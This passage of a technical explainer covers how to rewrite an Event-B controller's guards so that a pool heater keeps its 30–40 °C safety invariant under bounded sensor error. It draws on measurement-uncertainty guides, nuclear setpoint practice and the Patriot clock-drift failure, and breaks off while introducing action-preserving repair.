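# Keeping a safety invariant under sensor error: how to design a controller's guards when it acts on an uncertain state estimate

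## A heater, its safety invariant and its guards when the sensor is exact

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it in a desired condition. A thermostat does this for a room, and cruise control does it for a car. Engineers call the physical system the *plant* and its actual condition at a given moment the *true state*. For a pool heater, the plant is the pool and its water. Many controllers only need to work well most of the time, but when a single bad action can injure someone, the designer wants a proof that no action available to the controller can put the plant into a dangerous state.

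Such proofs normally assume that the controller knows the true state. Real sensors have errors, so the proofs may not hold in practice. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that starts from a controller that is safe when sensing is exact, adds a description of the sensor's error, and then rewrites the conditions under which the controller may act to account for that error. The paper's running example is a pool heater. We start with the exact-sensor version because the later versions all modify it.

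### The pool as a transition system

The pool has an unstable water source, so its temperature can change at random. The heater, which can also cool, must bring the water to between 30 and 40 °C. If T is the true temperature in whole degrees, the requirement 30 ≤ T ≤ 40 is the core of the *safety invariant*, the condition on the true state that must hold after every controller step. Safety invariants for different machines often have the same form. For example, the Mars rover model used in *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (Engels, Gruteser and Leuschel, 2026) has an invariant that sets a fixed maximum on the radiation at the rover's position.

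Kobayashi and colleagues describe the pool as a *transition system*, which is a set of states together with a rule that gives, for each state, the set of states that may come next. The rule gives a set because nobody knows how far the water source will push the temperature, and the designer need not decide in advance exactly how strongly the heater responds. The model leaves out clock time and the differential equations of heat flow. In a plant step, the temperature can jump up or down by any whole number of degrees. This assumption is very pessimistic, but a proof that holds under it also holds for any water supply whose temperature changes are more limited.

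It does create a difficulty. No controller could keep the water between 30 and 40 °C at every moment, since the next plant step might take it from 35 to 50. The model therefore has a second variable, the *turn*, with the value p just after a plant step and c just after a controller step. A state is a pair of turn and temperature, and the full safety invariant reads:

if turn = c, then 30 ≤ T ≤ 40.

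This condition requires nothing after a plant step. The heater guarantees only that one controller step repairs whatever the water source has done, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that nobody ever swims in water at 50 °C.

The turn variable only records which side moved last. No event in the model tests it, so the two sides need not alternate. The plant may change several times before the controller acts, and the controller may act twice in a row. *Towards a Cookbook for Modelling and Refinement of Control Problems* (Butler, 2009) gives one way to keep the plant from changing again before the controller responds, using a flag. Each plant step sets the flag, each controller step clears it, and no plant step can occur while it is set. The controller can still take several steps in a row. The heater's proof doesn't need this flag, because one controller step is enough after any number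 of plant steps.

### Events, parameters and guards

The model is written in Event-B, a formal language for describing systems that change in discrete steps and proving properties of them. Abrial introduced the language, which is based on set theory and first-order logic. An Event-B model lists the state variables, the invariants they should satisfy, and the *events* that can change them.

An event has up to three parts: a *parameter*, a *guard* and an *action*. *Reasoned Modelling with Event-B* (Butler, 2017) illustrates them with a system that controls entry to a building. The parameter of the event "enter" is the person entering. The guard is the test that must pass before the event may occur with that parameter, and here it requires the person to be a registered user who is outside. The action moves the person from the set of people outside to the set of people inside. An event is *enabled*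 in a state if at least one parameter value passes its guard in that state.

The pool's controller has three events, and each has one parameter d, a number of degrees.

| Event | Required temperature | Required change | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (raise by d) | T < 30 | 30 ≤ T + d ≤ 40 | At 24 °C, d may be 6 to 16 |
| Keep safe (change by d) | 30 ≤ T ≤ 40 | 30 ≤ T + d ≤ 40 | At 33 °C, d may be −3 to 7 |
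| Cool (lower by d) | T > 40 | 30 ≤ T − d ≤ 40 | At 46 °C, d may be 6 to 16 |

When the water is at 24 °C, the guards of "keep safe" and "cool" fail, so only "heat" remains. The controller may raise the temperature by at least 6 degrees, which brings the water to exactly 30 °C, and at most 16, which brings it to exactly 40 °C. At 33 °C it may do nothing (d = 0), let the water cool by up to 3 degrees, or warm it by up to 7. At 46 °C it must lower the temperature by at least 6 and at most 16 degrees.

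The guard allows eleven whole-number choices in each case, and the designer decides how the heater chooses among them. One heater might always aim for 35 °C, while another might make the smallest permitted change to save energy. Both policies are safe because they use only choices the guard allows, so the designer can switch between them without a new proof.

If cooling counts as a negative change, the three requirements on d turn out to be the same one:

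30 − T ≤ d ≤ 40 − T.

This is a ten-degree window that moves with the water temperature. For safety, the three guards together are equivalent to this window.

### Why the exact-sensor heater is safe

The standard way to prove an invariant is by induction, as described in Hoang's *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*. We first show that the invariant holds in every initial state. We then show that every event *preserves* it, meaning that if the invariant and the event's guard both hold before the event, the invariant holds in every state the action can produce. The invariant therefore holds in every state the system can reach.

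Rodin, the software platform for Event-B, turns this into a list of *proof obligations*, small logical statements that someone or something must prove. Each has hypotheses on the left of the symbol ⊢ and a goal on the right. With T′ for the temperature after the step, the obligation for "heat" comes down to

T < 30, 30 ≤ T + d ≤ 40, T′ = T + d ⊢ 30 ≤ T′ ≤ 40.

Replacing T + d by T′ in the second hypothesis gives the goal. The proofs for "keep safe" and "cool" are the same, except that "cool" has a minus sign. A plant step sets the turn to p, so the "if" part of the invariant is false and the invariant holds at any temperature. The proof works for any initial state that satisfies the invariant.

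If the guard of "heat" tested only whether T < 30, the controller could raise water at 25 °C by 20 degrees, to 45 °C, violating the invariant. The obligation would then have no proof because its second hypothesis would be missing.

An *inductive invariant* is a condition that implies safety and that every permitted step preserves. The heater's safety invariant is already inductive because of the turn variable. The condition 30 ≤ T ≤ 40 alone is not, since a plant step can break it. The heater is also unusually easy to verify because a controller step takes the water from any temperature straight into the safe range. The controller's three proofs therefore never used the assumption, which induction allows, that the invariant held before the step. Slower machinery cannot always reach its safe range in one step. In Butler (2009), *Using Event-B Refinement to Verify a Control Strategy*, the controller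 of a water tank can only switch a pump on or off, and the proof needs further invariants about how far the level can move between two decisions.

The few lines of algebra above cover every temperature, which a computer search for violations could not do. The temperature in the model can be any whole number, and so can the jump in a plant step, so a search through individual states would never finish. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that this kind of search, known as model checking, guarantees correctness only up to the bound it has explored.

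For larger systems the algebra is longer, but people seldom do all of it by hand. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have used Event-B in rail, aerospace and medical systems, and that Rodin discharges most proof obligations automatically. Language models can now do much of the modelling too. Wang and colleagues built a system that writes an Event-B model from requirements in ordinary language, then repairs the model and its proofs together. It discharged 97.86% of the obligations across 27 test systems, which averaged about 182 obligations each.

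A successful check applies only to the model. In the same study, an earlier tool produced a model of a program that searches for the smallest value of a function. The model passed model checking, although it was correct only when that value was 3. A person has to judge whether an Event-B model describes the real pool, and the most doubtful part of the heater model is its description of the sensor.

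### Never stuck, and never two events at once

An event that can produce no next state preserves every invariant, because it has no outcomes that could violate one. Event-B therefore also requires *feasibility*, meaning that whenever an event's guard is true, its action must have at least one possible result. The heater's action is clearly feasible, since adding d to T always gives exactly one number. Feasibility is harder to prove when an action chooses from a set. In Hoang's example, a club opens new courses, and the action may pick any larger set of open courses that stays within a limit, so one has to prove that such a set exists.

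A feasible controller may still be unable to act. If all three controller events have guards that are never true, the model is feasible and preserves the invariant, but the heater never acts and the plant alone determines the water temperature. The controller is then *stuck*. The usual Event-B deadlock check would not detect this, because it requires only that some event be enabled, and the plant's event in the pool model always is.

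Kobayashi and colleagues therefore impose a stricter rule, which they call partitioning, that exactly one controller event is enabled in every state. The first part of this rule, that at least one event is enabled, ensures that the controller is never stuck. The heater satisfies this part because every temperature is below 30 °C, from 30 to 40 °C, or above 40 °C, and the guards permit some change in each range, such as the one that leads to 35 °C.

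Safety does not require the other half, that no two controller events are enabled together. The proof treated each event separately, so two safe events would remain safe if their guards overlapped. Event-B also allows overlapping guards, which merely leave the choice of event open. The rule helps when the controller is unsure of the temperature. Because the true temperature determines which event is right under these guards ("heat" at 24 °C, "keep safe" at 33 °C), the controller can list the events that might be right and look for a change that all of them would permit. The single sliding window would be just as safe with an exact sensor, but it would lose the information about which event is right.

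### What the guard can test

So far, the guards have tested T, but a real heater can test only a sensor reading, r. The proof carries over to a real heater only if r always equals T.

Modellers have long distinguished a quantity's actual value from its sensed value. In Butler's account of the water tank, the actual level is a "monitored" variable that belongs to the environment, and the sensed level is an "input" variable that belongs to the controller. Butler's cookbook gives the controller its own copy of each measured quantity, but an invariant requires the copy to equal the physical value whenever the copy is up to date. The Event-B wiki's *Development of a Heating Controller System* describes a heater that averages two temperature sensors and switches on when the average falls below a target. The description gives no bound on the difference between that average and the actual temperature.

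Such a gap breaks the safety proof for the pool. The guard of "heat" becomes r < 30 and 30 ≤ r + d ≤ 40, but the action still changes the water's true temperature to T + d, and the safety invariant still applies to that temperature. The proof obligation for "heat" held earlier because the same T appeared in the guard and the goal. Now the guard contains r and the goal contains T, so one can't be substituted for the other. The guard therefore needs a condition on r and d that ensures 30 ≤ T + d ≤ 40 whatever the true temperature T is.

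## Describing the sensing error and finding where the guards fail

If a reading may be wrong by any amount, no test on it can keep the water safe. Water at 5 °C and water at 60 °C could then both produce a reading of 35 °C, and no single change of temperature suits both. The designer therefore begins by stating how wrong the sensor can be.

### The error as a set of possible true states

Kobayashi and colleagues write the error as a function, ε, from what the controller perceives to the set of true states the plant may be in. For a pool thermometer that can be wrong by up to 3 °C in either direction, the function is

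ε(r) = all T with r − 3 ≤ T ≤ r + 3.

When the reading is 29 °C, the set of possible true states covers temperatures from 26 to 32 °C. The *error bound*, Δ, is the largest gap between the reading and the true temperature, so here Δ = 3. The set contains no probabilities, so the designer has to guard against 32 °C as carefully as against 29 °C. The set must always contain the reading itself. The turn variable has no error.

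A function can also describe sensors that a single number describes badly. If a thermometer may read up to 3 °C too low but never more than 1 °C too high, the possible true states run from r − 1 to r + 3. The error may also depend on the temperature. The data sheet for a common sensor chip, Maxim Integrated's *DS18B20 Programmable Resolution 1-Wire Digital Thermometer* (2019), gives an error of ±0.5 °C between −10 and 85 °C, and ±1 °C above that, up to 100 °C. These ranges refer to the true temperature, but ε takes the reading as its input, so the designer has to find every true temperature that could produce a given reading. A reading of 85.3 °C could come from any true temperature between 84.8 and 86.3 °C.

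### Two copies of the state

The exact-sensor model has one temperature. Kobayashi and colleagues rewrite it into a model with two, the true temperature T and the reading r, and call this step *uncertainty injection*. Their software does the rewriting automatically.

| Part of the model | Exact sensor | After uncertainty injection |
|---|---|---|
| Guards of the plant's events | Test T | Test T |
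| Guards of the heater's events | Test T | Test r |
| Actions | Change T | Change T, then take a new reading r with T in ε(r) |
| Safety invariant | Limits T | Limits T |

The new model has a second invariant, that T always lies in ε(r). The proof is trivial, since every event ends with a new reading that satisfies this condition by definition. The error bound is an assumption the designer has put into the model, and no proof tool can check whether the real thermometer meets it.

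The three temperature ranges now divide up the readings, so exactly one heater event is still enabled at every reading. The heater therefore never gets stuck, but it may now do the wrong thing.

### Where the guards fail

With Δ = 3, the proof obligation for "heat" becomes

r < 30, 30 ≤ r + d ≤ 40, r − 3 ≤ T ≤ r + 3, T′ = T + d ⊢ 30 ≤ T′ ≤ 40.

The goal no longer follows. The new temperature is T′ = (r + d) + (T − r). The guard keeps r + d between 30 and 40, and the error bound keeps T − r between −3 and 3, so we can conclude only that 27 ≤ T′ ≤ 43. The same calculation applies to "keep safe" and "cool", and for a general error bound Δ the range is 30 − Δ to 40 + Δ.

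In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, the water is at 32 °C but the thermometer shows 29 °C. The "heat" event is enabled and permits a rise of 11 degrees, since 29 + 11 = 40. The water therefore reaches 43 °C, which violates the safety invariant by exceeding its upper limit.

Here the sensing error also led to the wrong event. At 32 °C the right event was "keep safe", which would have permitted a rise of at most 8 degrees. The failure can also happen with the right event. If the water is at 29 °C and the reading is 26 °C, "heat" is correct, but its guard permits a rise of 14 degrees and the water again reaches 43 °C. The guards can also fail at the lower end of the safe range. If the water is at 30 °C and the reading is 33 °C, "keep safe" permits a drop of 3 degrees, to 27 °C.

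Testing could easily miss these cases. At a reading of 29 °C, the guard permits eleven whole-degree changes, and the water may be at any of seven whole-degree temperatures. Only 12 of the 77 combinations end outside the safe range. A heater that always aims for 35 °C would never produce an unsafe combination, because its water would end up between 32 and 38 °C. A heater that makes the smallest permitted change would aim for 30 °C whenever the reading was low, and could leave the water at 27 °C. The designer can therefore no longer switch freely between these two policies.

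The problem affects self-driving cars as well as heaters. In an example from *Transformation of controller software for ensuring safe behavior under perceptual uncertainty*, a National Institute of Informatics news release about the method, a car perceives a gap of 5 m to another car when the gap is only 4 m, and collides with it.

### Where the three degrees come from

In practice, Δ has to be calculated from several separate errors. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from the body that accredits British laboratories, describes these errors for an ordinary thermometer.

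A laboratory calibrates the thermometer against a better one, which also has some error. The laboratory checks only a few temperatures. If it checked 15, 20 and 25 °C, the user has to estimate the error at 23 °C and allow for that estimate being wrong. After calibration, the thermometer's error slowly changes, which is called *drift*. If there is too little history to predict the drift, the user has to set a limit on the drift based on past changes. Rounding adds an error of up to half a display step in each direction, so a display of 23.4 °C with steps of 0.1 °C stands for anything from 23.35 to 23.45 °C.

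Delay causes an error even with a perfect sensor, because the water temperature may change between the measurement and the heater's action. The largest error from delay is the age of the reading times the fastest rate at which the water temperature can change. If pool water can change by at most 0.1 °C per minute, a five-minute-old reading adds 0.5 °C to Δ. Finer rounding can mean a longer delay. The DS18B20 needs up to 94 milliseconds to measure in steps of 0.5 °C, and up to 750 milliseconds for steps of 0.0625 °C.

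A plant step in the heater model can be of any size, so the rate of change has no upper limit, and no finite Δ would cover a delay between the reading and the heater's action. The model therefore assumes that the reading describes the water at the moment the heater acts.

The designer also has to decide which temperature T represents. UKAS raises this question for a room, where someone might want the temperature at one spot or the average over the whole room. A thermometer next to the pool's inlet may measure the incoming water accurately, but its reading may still be far from the temperature of the water people swim in.

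Suppose the pool's thermometer has a calibration error of at most 1.5 °C, shows whole degrees and drifts by at most 1 °C between calibrations. Rounding then adds 0.5 °C, and delay adds nothing because the model assumes a fresh reading. In the worst case all the errors point the same way:

Δ = 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.

If each of the limits is correct, so is the sum, however the errors are related to each other.

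### Why the root-sum-square figure is not a bound

Engineers often combine such limits by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives

√(1.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = √3.5 ≈ 1.87.

The result is smaller because independent errors seldom all reach their limits in the same direction. An error of 3 °C is still possible, so a smaller Δ would not cover every case, although it would leave the heater more choices.

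The method was meant for standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of an error. NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* explains that combining them this way gives another standard deviation. If the total error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 68% of errors are no larger than that. UKAS therefore converts each limit to a standard deviation first, dividing it by √3 if every error within the limit is equally likely. For the pool thermometer, the combined standard deviation is then about 1.08 °C. UKAS usually doubles this to 2.16 °C, which covers about 95% of cases. Tripling it gives 3.24 °C, which is more than the worst case, because a normal distribution has no maximum error, whereas the thermometer's three errors cannot add up to more than 3 °C.

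If the three errors are independent and evenly spread within their limits, their total exceeds 1.87 °C in about 8% of cases. These cases are concentrated in certain thermometers, because calibration error and drift barely change from one reading to the next. A thermometer that reads 1.5 °C low from calibration and another 1 °C low from drift is always between 2 and 3 °C low, so a bound of 1.87 °C is wrong at every reading for its pool.

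Worst-case addition also fails if the figures being added are not true limits. Maxim Integrated states in a footnote that the DS18B20's error figures are "3-sigma values", meaning three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of them are larger. Calibration certificates usually quote a 95% figure, and UKAS tells laboratories not to inflate it as a safety factor, because the stated 95% would then be false. A designer who wants a guarantee has to find out what each "±" means before adding the figures. Guards can also use a bound that holds only with some probability, but they then support a weaker claim.

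### How nuclear plants set their trip points

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they decide at what reading a reactor should shut itself down, or *trip*. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the rule that the automatic action must correct the situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, the specification for one reactor, the reactor trips when the indicated power reaches 109% of full power. Because of calibration and measurement errors, the actual power at that moment could be as high as 112%, so the safety analysis uses 112%. The trip setting is a guard on the reading, the 112% is a bound on the true state, and the 3 percentage points between them correspond to Δ.

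An earlier draft of the guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), goes into more detail, though the commission issued it for public comment and not as its official position. It distinguishes the *setpoint*, the value engineers choose, from the *trip point*, the true value at which the trip happens, which nobody can know exactly. The draft calls for separating the setpoint from the limit in the safety analysis by at least the instrument's total uncertainty.

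The draft allows the root-sum-square method only for errors that are independent and normally distributed, and does not allow it for combining successive periods of drift. If an instrument drifts by up to 1% in six months, the allowance for a year is 2%, not the 1.4% that root-sum-square would give. Adding the drifts is the safe choice because an instrument may keep drifting in the same direction.

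Engineers and regulators had argued about this for years. In its 2021 guide, the NRC considers a device that drifts 0.25% every six months and is calibrated every 24 months. Adding the four six-month drifts gives an allowance of 1%, while taking their root-sum-square gives 0.5%. The final guide describes both positions but does not repeat the draft's rule. It endorses an industry standard that combines random, independent errors statistically and allows engineers to add the others directly.

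This practice doesn't give a worst-case bound either. The standard requires limits that cover at least 95% of the random errors, with 95% confidence. The NRC calculates in the draft that measurement error then has at most a 2.5% chance of pushing the trip point past the limit, since only half of the larger errors are in the dangerous direction. The reactor method is a good way to keep track of the separate errors, but a Δ calculated to this standard would not support the heater's proof.

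### What the error bound takes for granted

The heater's error bound depends on three assumptions. The first is that the true temperature always lies in the set ε(r). When it doesn't, the reading may still look normal. For example, if the thermometer shows 29 °C while the water is at 34 °C, the present guards permit a rise to 45 °C. Guards rewritten for Δ = 3 could also allow an overshoot, because their proof assumes that the true temperature is in ε(r). Nuclear operators look for such errors when they recalibrate. If a setpoint has moved by more than expected since the last calibration, either the equipment is faulty or the uncertainty analysis is wrong. Comparing successive readings can also reveal some of these errors while the controller is running.

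The second assumption is that errors do not accumulate from step to step. In the model, every step ends with a new reading that obeys the same bound. A thermometer that always reads 3 °C low satisfies this assumption because its error never grows. A controller that took one reading and then estimated the temperature by adding up its own changes would violate it, since every inaccurate change would add to the error.

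In February 1991, a US Patriot missile-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer used the time since start-up to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, and a small inaccuracy in that time grew as the system ran. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the predicted area was off by 7 metres after one hour, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. After about 20 hours, the target was outside the area the radar was checking, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours when it failed. A short test would have found only a small error, and any fixed bound Δ would eventually have been exceeded. Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the failure, because each restart reset the clock to zero.

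The third assumption is that the sensor is not faulty and that every reading is a measurement. When the DS18B20 powers up, its temperature register contains 85 °C until the chip makes its first measurement. If the controller reads the register too early while the water is at 35 °C, the guard of "cool" requires a drop of 45 to 55 degrees. In the model, this takes the water to −10 °C or below. The chip's checksum would not catch the error, because it detects transmission errors and the chip transmitted the value correctly. A reading of 85 °C is implausible for a pool, but a sensor stuck at 29 °C would be harder to notice, and the controller would heat the water at every step.

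## Deriving guards from the actions that are safe in every possible true state

With an error bound of 3 degrees, the guards permitted a rise of 11 degrees at a reading of 29 °C, although the water might already have been at 32 °C and would then have reached 43 °C. A rise of 6 degrees would have been safe, because it takes water at any temperature from 26 to 32 °C to between 32 and 38 °C. The controller doesn't need to know the water's true temperature if it only makes changes that are safe from every temperature within the error bound.

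### The shared-action rule

A *shared action* is one that the controller could safely take in every possible true state. The repaired guard permits shared actions and nothing else. Write A(T, d) for the set of states that an action with parameter d can produce from the true state T. The guard permits d at reading r only if

for every T in ε(r), A(T, d) has at least one member, and all its members satisfy the safety invariant.

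The words "at least one member" ensure feasibility.

We can prove by induction that this rule is sufficient. The model's second invariant is that the true state T is in ε(r) whenever the controller acts. So if the guard permits d, every state in A(T, d) satisfies the safety invariant, including the new true state. The step ends with a new reading that obeys the same error bound, so the same argument applies to the next step. Plant steps still cannot break the safety invariant, so it holds in every state the system can reach.

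The same d has to work for every T. Having a separate safe change for each T is not enough, because water at T degrees can always take a change of 35 − T, however bad the thermometer is. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) sets the same requirement for machines that estimate their state from measurements such as camera images. A single control input has to pass the safety test in the worst state that fits the measurement.

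The rule also covers a heater that doesn't deliver exactly the change the controller orders, because A(T, d) may contain several states. If the real change can differ from d by up to 1 degree, the guard must allow d only when T + d − 1 ≥ 30 °C and T + d + 1 ≤ 40 °C for every possible T.

### Why no looser guard is safe

Suppose a guard permits a change d at reading r, and d would be unsafe from one of the possible true states. If the plant can be in that state while the sensor shows r, the controller may make the change and violate the invariant. Therefore, a safe guard that tests only the reading permits no action that the rule forbids.

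This argument assumes that every possible true state can occur together with the reading. In the pool model it can, because a plant step can take the water to any temperature, and the next reading can be any value within 3 degrees of it. Other plants are more restricted. If nothing could cool the pool below 28 °C, for example, a reading of 29 °C would mean that the water was between 28 and 32 °C. A rise of 2 degrees would then be safe, although it is unsafe if the water may be at 26 °C. A designer who knows such a fact should include it in ε so that the rule permits the extra changes.

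Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves a general version of this result. If a fact must be true whenever an agent takes an action, then the agent must *know* the fact whenever it takes the action. Here, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation where the agent would have the same information. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse Alice, who has plenty, because a machine that paid her without the connection would also pay a customer with an empty account. Similarly, when the heater's sensor reads 29 °C, the guard has to forbid a rise of 11 degrees, even though the water may really be at 26 °C, where that rise would do no harm.

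Moses's theorem covers only actions that the agent's information fully determines, so it does not cover a heater that picks at random among the changes its guard permits. The argument still works for this heater because the guard permits the same changes whenever the reading is the same.

### Plants that need more than one step

After any permitted change, the heater can handle whatever the water source does next. A train, however, can be in a safe place but already moving too fast to stop before the next signal. For plants like this, the guard has to preserve an inductive invariant, which replaces the safety invariant in the proof above. The guard is then the loosest one that preserves the chosen inductive invariant, but a better choice might permit more actions.

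Game theory gives a way to find the loosest guard. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) describes a game in which Eve, who corresponds to the controller, tries to avoid forbidden states whatever her opponent Adam does. Eve doesn't see the exact state, so she keeps track of her *belief*, the set of states the game may be in. The method finds the largest collection of beliefs such that no belief contains a forbidden state and, for each belief, Eve has at least one action that keeps her updated belief in the collection whatever Adam does. Eve is safe as long as she takes only such actions. To compute the collection for a finite game, one can start with all beliefs that contain no forbidden state, delete those that leave Eve without such an action, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.

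A plant with 20 states can have up to 1,048,575 beliefs, one for each non-empty set of states. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007), which credits the construction for safety games to Reif, presents an algorithm that avoids building the whole game on sets by working with collections of sets in which no set contains another. For safety this loses nothing, because a strategy that works from every state in a set also works from every state in its subsets. Some shields for learned controllers use the same intersection of safe actions.

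### The heater's new guard

For the heater, A(T, d) contains only T + d, so the rule requires 30 ≤ T + d ≤ 40 for every T from r − Δ to r + Δ. Only the two extreme temperatures matter. The coldest possible water sets the smallest permitted change, because r − Δ + d must be at least 30. The hottest possible water sets the largest, because r + Δ + d must be at most 40. Together these give

30 + Δ − r ≤ d ≤ 40 − Δ − r.

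When Δ = 0, this is the ten-degree window of the exact-sensor heater, with r in place of T. Each degree of sensing error removes a degree from each end, so the window is 10 − 2Δ degrees wide and is empty when Δ exceeds 5. For Δ = 3, it is 4 degrees wide and contains five whole-degree changes.

| Reading (°C) | Possible true temperatures (°C) | Changes the old guards permit | Changes the new guard permits |
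|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 24 to 30 | 3 to 13 | 6 to 10 |
| 29 | 26 to 32 | 1 to 11 | 4 to 8 |
| 35 | 32 to 38 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| 38 | 35 to 41 | −8 to 2 | −5 to −1 |

At a reading of 38 °C, the heater has to cool the water by at least 1 degree because the water may be at 41 °C, even though the reading is inside the safe range. Doing nothing (d = 0) is permitted only at readings from 33 to 37 °C, so a designer can't assume it is always safe.

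The new guard also forbids many changes that would have done no harm. At a reading of 29 °C, it removes six of the eleven changes that the old guards permitted: rises of 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 degrees. Across the seven possible true temperatures, these make 42 combinations of change and temperature, of which 12 are the unsafe ones counted earlier and 30 are safe. The guard blocks the safe combinations too because the controller can't distinguish them from the unsafe ones from the reading.

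In return, the designer can again switch freely between policies. A heater that always aims for 35 °C behaves as before. A heater that makes the smallest permitted change now aims for 33 °C instead of 30 °C when the reading is low, and the water ends up between 30 and 36 °C.

### Shrinking the safe band

Adding r to each part of the formula gives

30 + Δ ≤ r + d ≤ 40 − Δ.

This is the same guard as before, but with a narrower target range. With Δ = 3, the controller can treat its reading as exact as long as it aims for 33 to 37 °C instead of 30 to 40 °C.

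Control engineers call this *constraint tightening*. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) uses it in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead with a model of the plant, carries out the first step and then plans again. The plan has to keep the estimated state inside a reduced set, made up of the points that stay within the allowed set when any possible estimation error is added to them. This reduced set is the Pontryagin difference of the allowed set and the error set. For the pool, the allowed set is 30 to 40, the error set is −3 to 3, and their difference is 33 to 37. The paper computes a separate reduced set for each step of the plan and has to assume that none of them is empty.

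The shortcut works for the pool because the heater adds the same d to the water whatever its temperature. If the water is 3 degrees warmer than the reading before the step, it ends up 3 degrees warmer than r + d. Many plants don't behave this way. Suppose the pool is replaced by a chemical tank whose reaction gives off more heat when it is warmer, so that every step increases the distance from 35 °C by half:

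T′ = 35 + 1.5 × (T − 35) + d.

At a reading of 35 °C, the band from 33 to 37 °C would permit d = 2. If the tank is really at 38 °C, it then reaches 41.5 °C, and the sensing error of 3 degrees has become an error of 4.5 degrees. At the same reading, the shared-action rule permits only changes between −0.5 and 0.5.

The shortcut can also be too strict. Suppose the controller warms the pool by replacing a fraction f of the water with water at 60 °C. The more water it replaces, the less the original temperature affects the result. At a reading of 20 °C with Δ = 3, the rule permits replacing between about 30.2% and 45.9% of the water, while aiming for 33 to 37 °C permits only 32.5% to 42.5%.

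Dean and colleagues handle such effects with a margin that changes over time. They describe safety with a function that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe, and they limit how fast its value may fall. To allow for sensing error, they tighten this limit by an amount proportional to the error bound at the current measurement. The amount also grows with the size of the control input, because an input's effect may depend on a state that the controller knows only roughly. A strong input can therefore fail the test when a weaker one would pass. The test may reject some actions that are safe in every possible true state, because it uses upper bounds on how quickly the relevant quantities change with the state. But standard optimisation methods can find an input that passes it while the machine is running. They tried the method on a simulated Segway.

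A single band also fails if the error bound depends on the reading, because the guard must use the bound that applies when the controller decides. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree at readings from 30 to 40 °C, and to within 4 degrees at all others. At a reading of 20 °C, the water may be anywhere from 16 to 24 °C, so only rises of 14 to 16 degrees are certain to bring it between 30 and 40 °C. A designer might instead shrink the band by only 1 degree at each end, to 31–39 °C, because the thermometer is more accurate at the temperatures the water is meant to reach. At the same reading, this band permits a rise of 19 degrees, which could take the water from 24 to 43 °C.

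### Machines with only a few actions

The heater can make any whole-degree change, but many machines have only a few settings. Suppose instead that it can only raise the water by 8 degrees, lower it by 8 degrees or leave it alone. With an exact sensor, at least one of these actions is safe at every temperature from 22 to 48 °C. With Δ = 3, a reading of 31 °C requires a change of 2 to 6 degrees, which this heater cannot make. The guard is still correct, but it permits none of the three actions at this reading or at 30, 32, 38, 39 and 40 °C, so the designer has to provide smaller steps or a better thermometer.

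The controller in an ordinary on/off thermostat chooses when to switch the heater, not a final temperature. *DesCert* (2022), which deals with designing software for certification, describes a thermostat that has to keep a room between a low and a high limit. It switches the heater on when the sensed temperature falls below the low limit plus a margin, and off when it rises above the high limit minus the same margin. The margin has to cover both the sensing error and how much the room can warm or cool before the switch takes effect. The design assumes a maximum rate at which the room temperature can change, and a delay of at most a tenth of a second between the sensor and the heater controller.

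When each action is a manoeuvre, the designer has to apply the shared-action rule directly. In an example from *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), a pilot can fly straight ahead or enter a circle to avoid an intruder aircraft. The model has one test for each choice, and both tests use the intruder's speed, which a sensor measures with an error of at most Δ. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require each test to hold for every speed within Δ of the measured one.

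The sensing error affects only the choice to fly straight. In the test for circling, every term contains the intruder's speed as a factor, so it cancels out and the result is the same at any speed above zero. The circle is safe if the intruder's straight path stays clear of it, however fast the intruder flies. The test for flying straight depends linearly on the speed, so the software needs to check only the lowest and highest possible speeds.

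A camera system may mistake one kind of object for another, and this error has no size in degrees or metres by which to shrink a band. The shared-action rule still makes sense if ε gives the set of objects that might really be there. The National Institute of Informatics listed such misclassification as future work for the method of Kobayashi and colleagues.

### Finding which events may be right

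The formula for d replaces the heater's three events with a single test. This is enough for safety, but designers often put other requirements into their events. Kobayashi and colleagues describe an energy-saving heater whose "keep safe" event may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees, while the other two events have no such limit. At a reading of 27 °C, the formula permits changes of 6 to 10 degrees. If the water is really at 30 °C, "keep safe" is the right event, and its limit rules out all of these changes.

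Kobayashi and colleagues therefore derive the new guards from the original events. For each reading, they first list the events that may be right. Under the partitioning rule, each true temperature has exactly one right event, so each reading has a definite list. With Δ = 3 and temperatures in whole degrees, the lists are as follows.

| Reading | Events that may be right |
|---|---|
| 26 °C or below | Heat |
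| 27 to 32 °C | Heat, keep safe |
| 33 to 37 °C | Keep safe |
| 38 to 43 °C | Keep safe, cool |
| 44 °C or above | Cool |

The repaired model has one event for each list. Kobayashi and colleagues call an event *heterogeneous* if its list contains more than one original event. Since every reading has exactly one list, at most one controller event can be enabled at a time. They offer two ways to decide what each new event may do.

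### Action-preserving repair

In *action-preserving* repair, a new event may produce only outcomes that every original event on its list allows. At a reading of 29 °C, the list contains "heat" and "keep safe". The construction has three steps.

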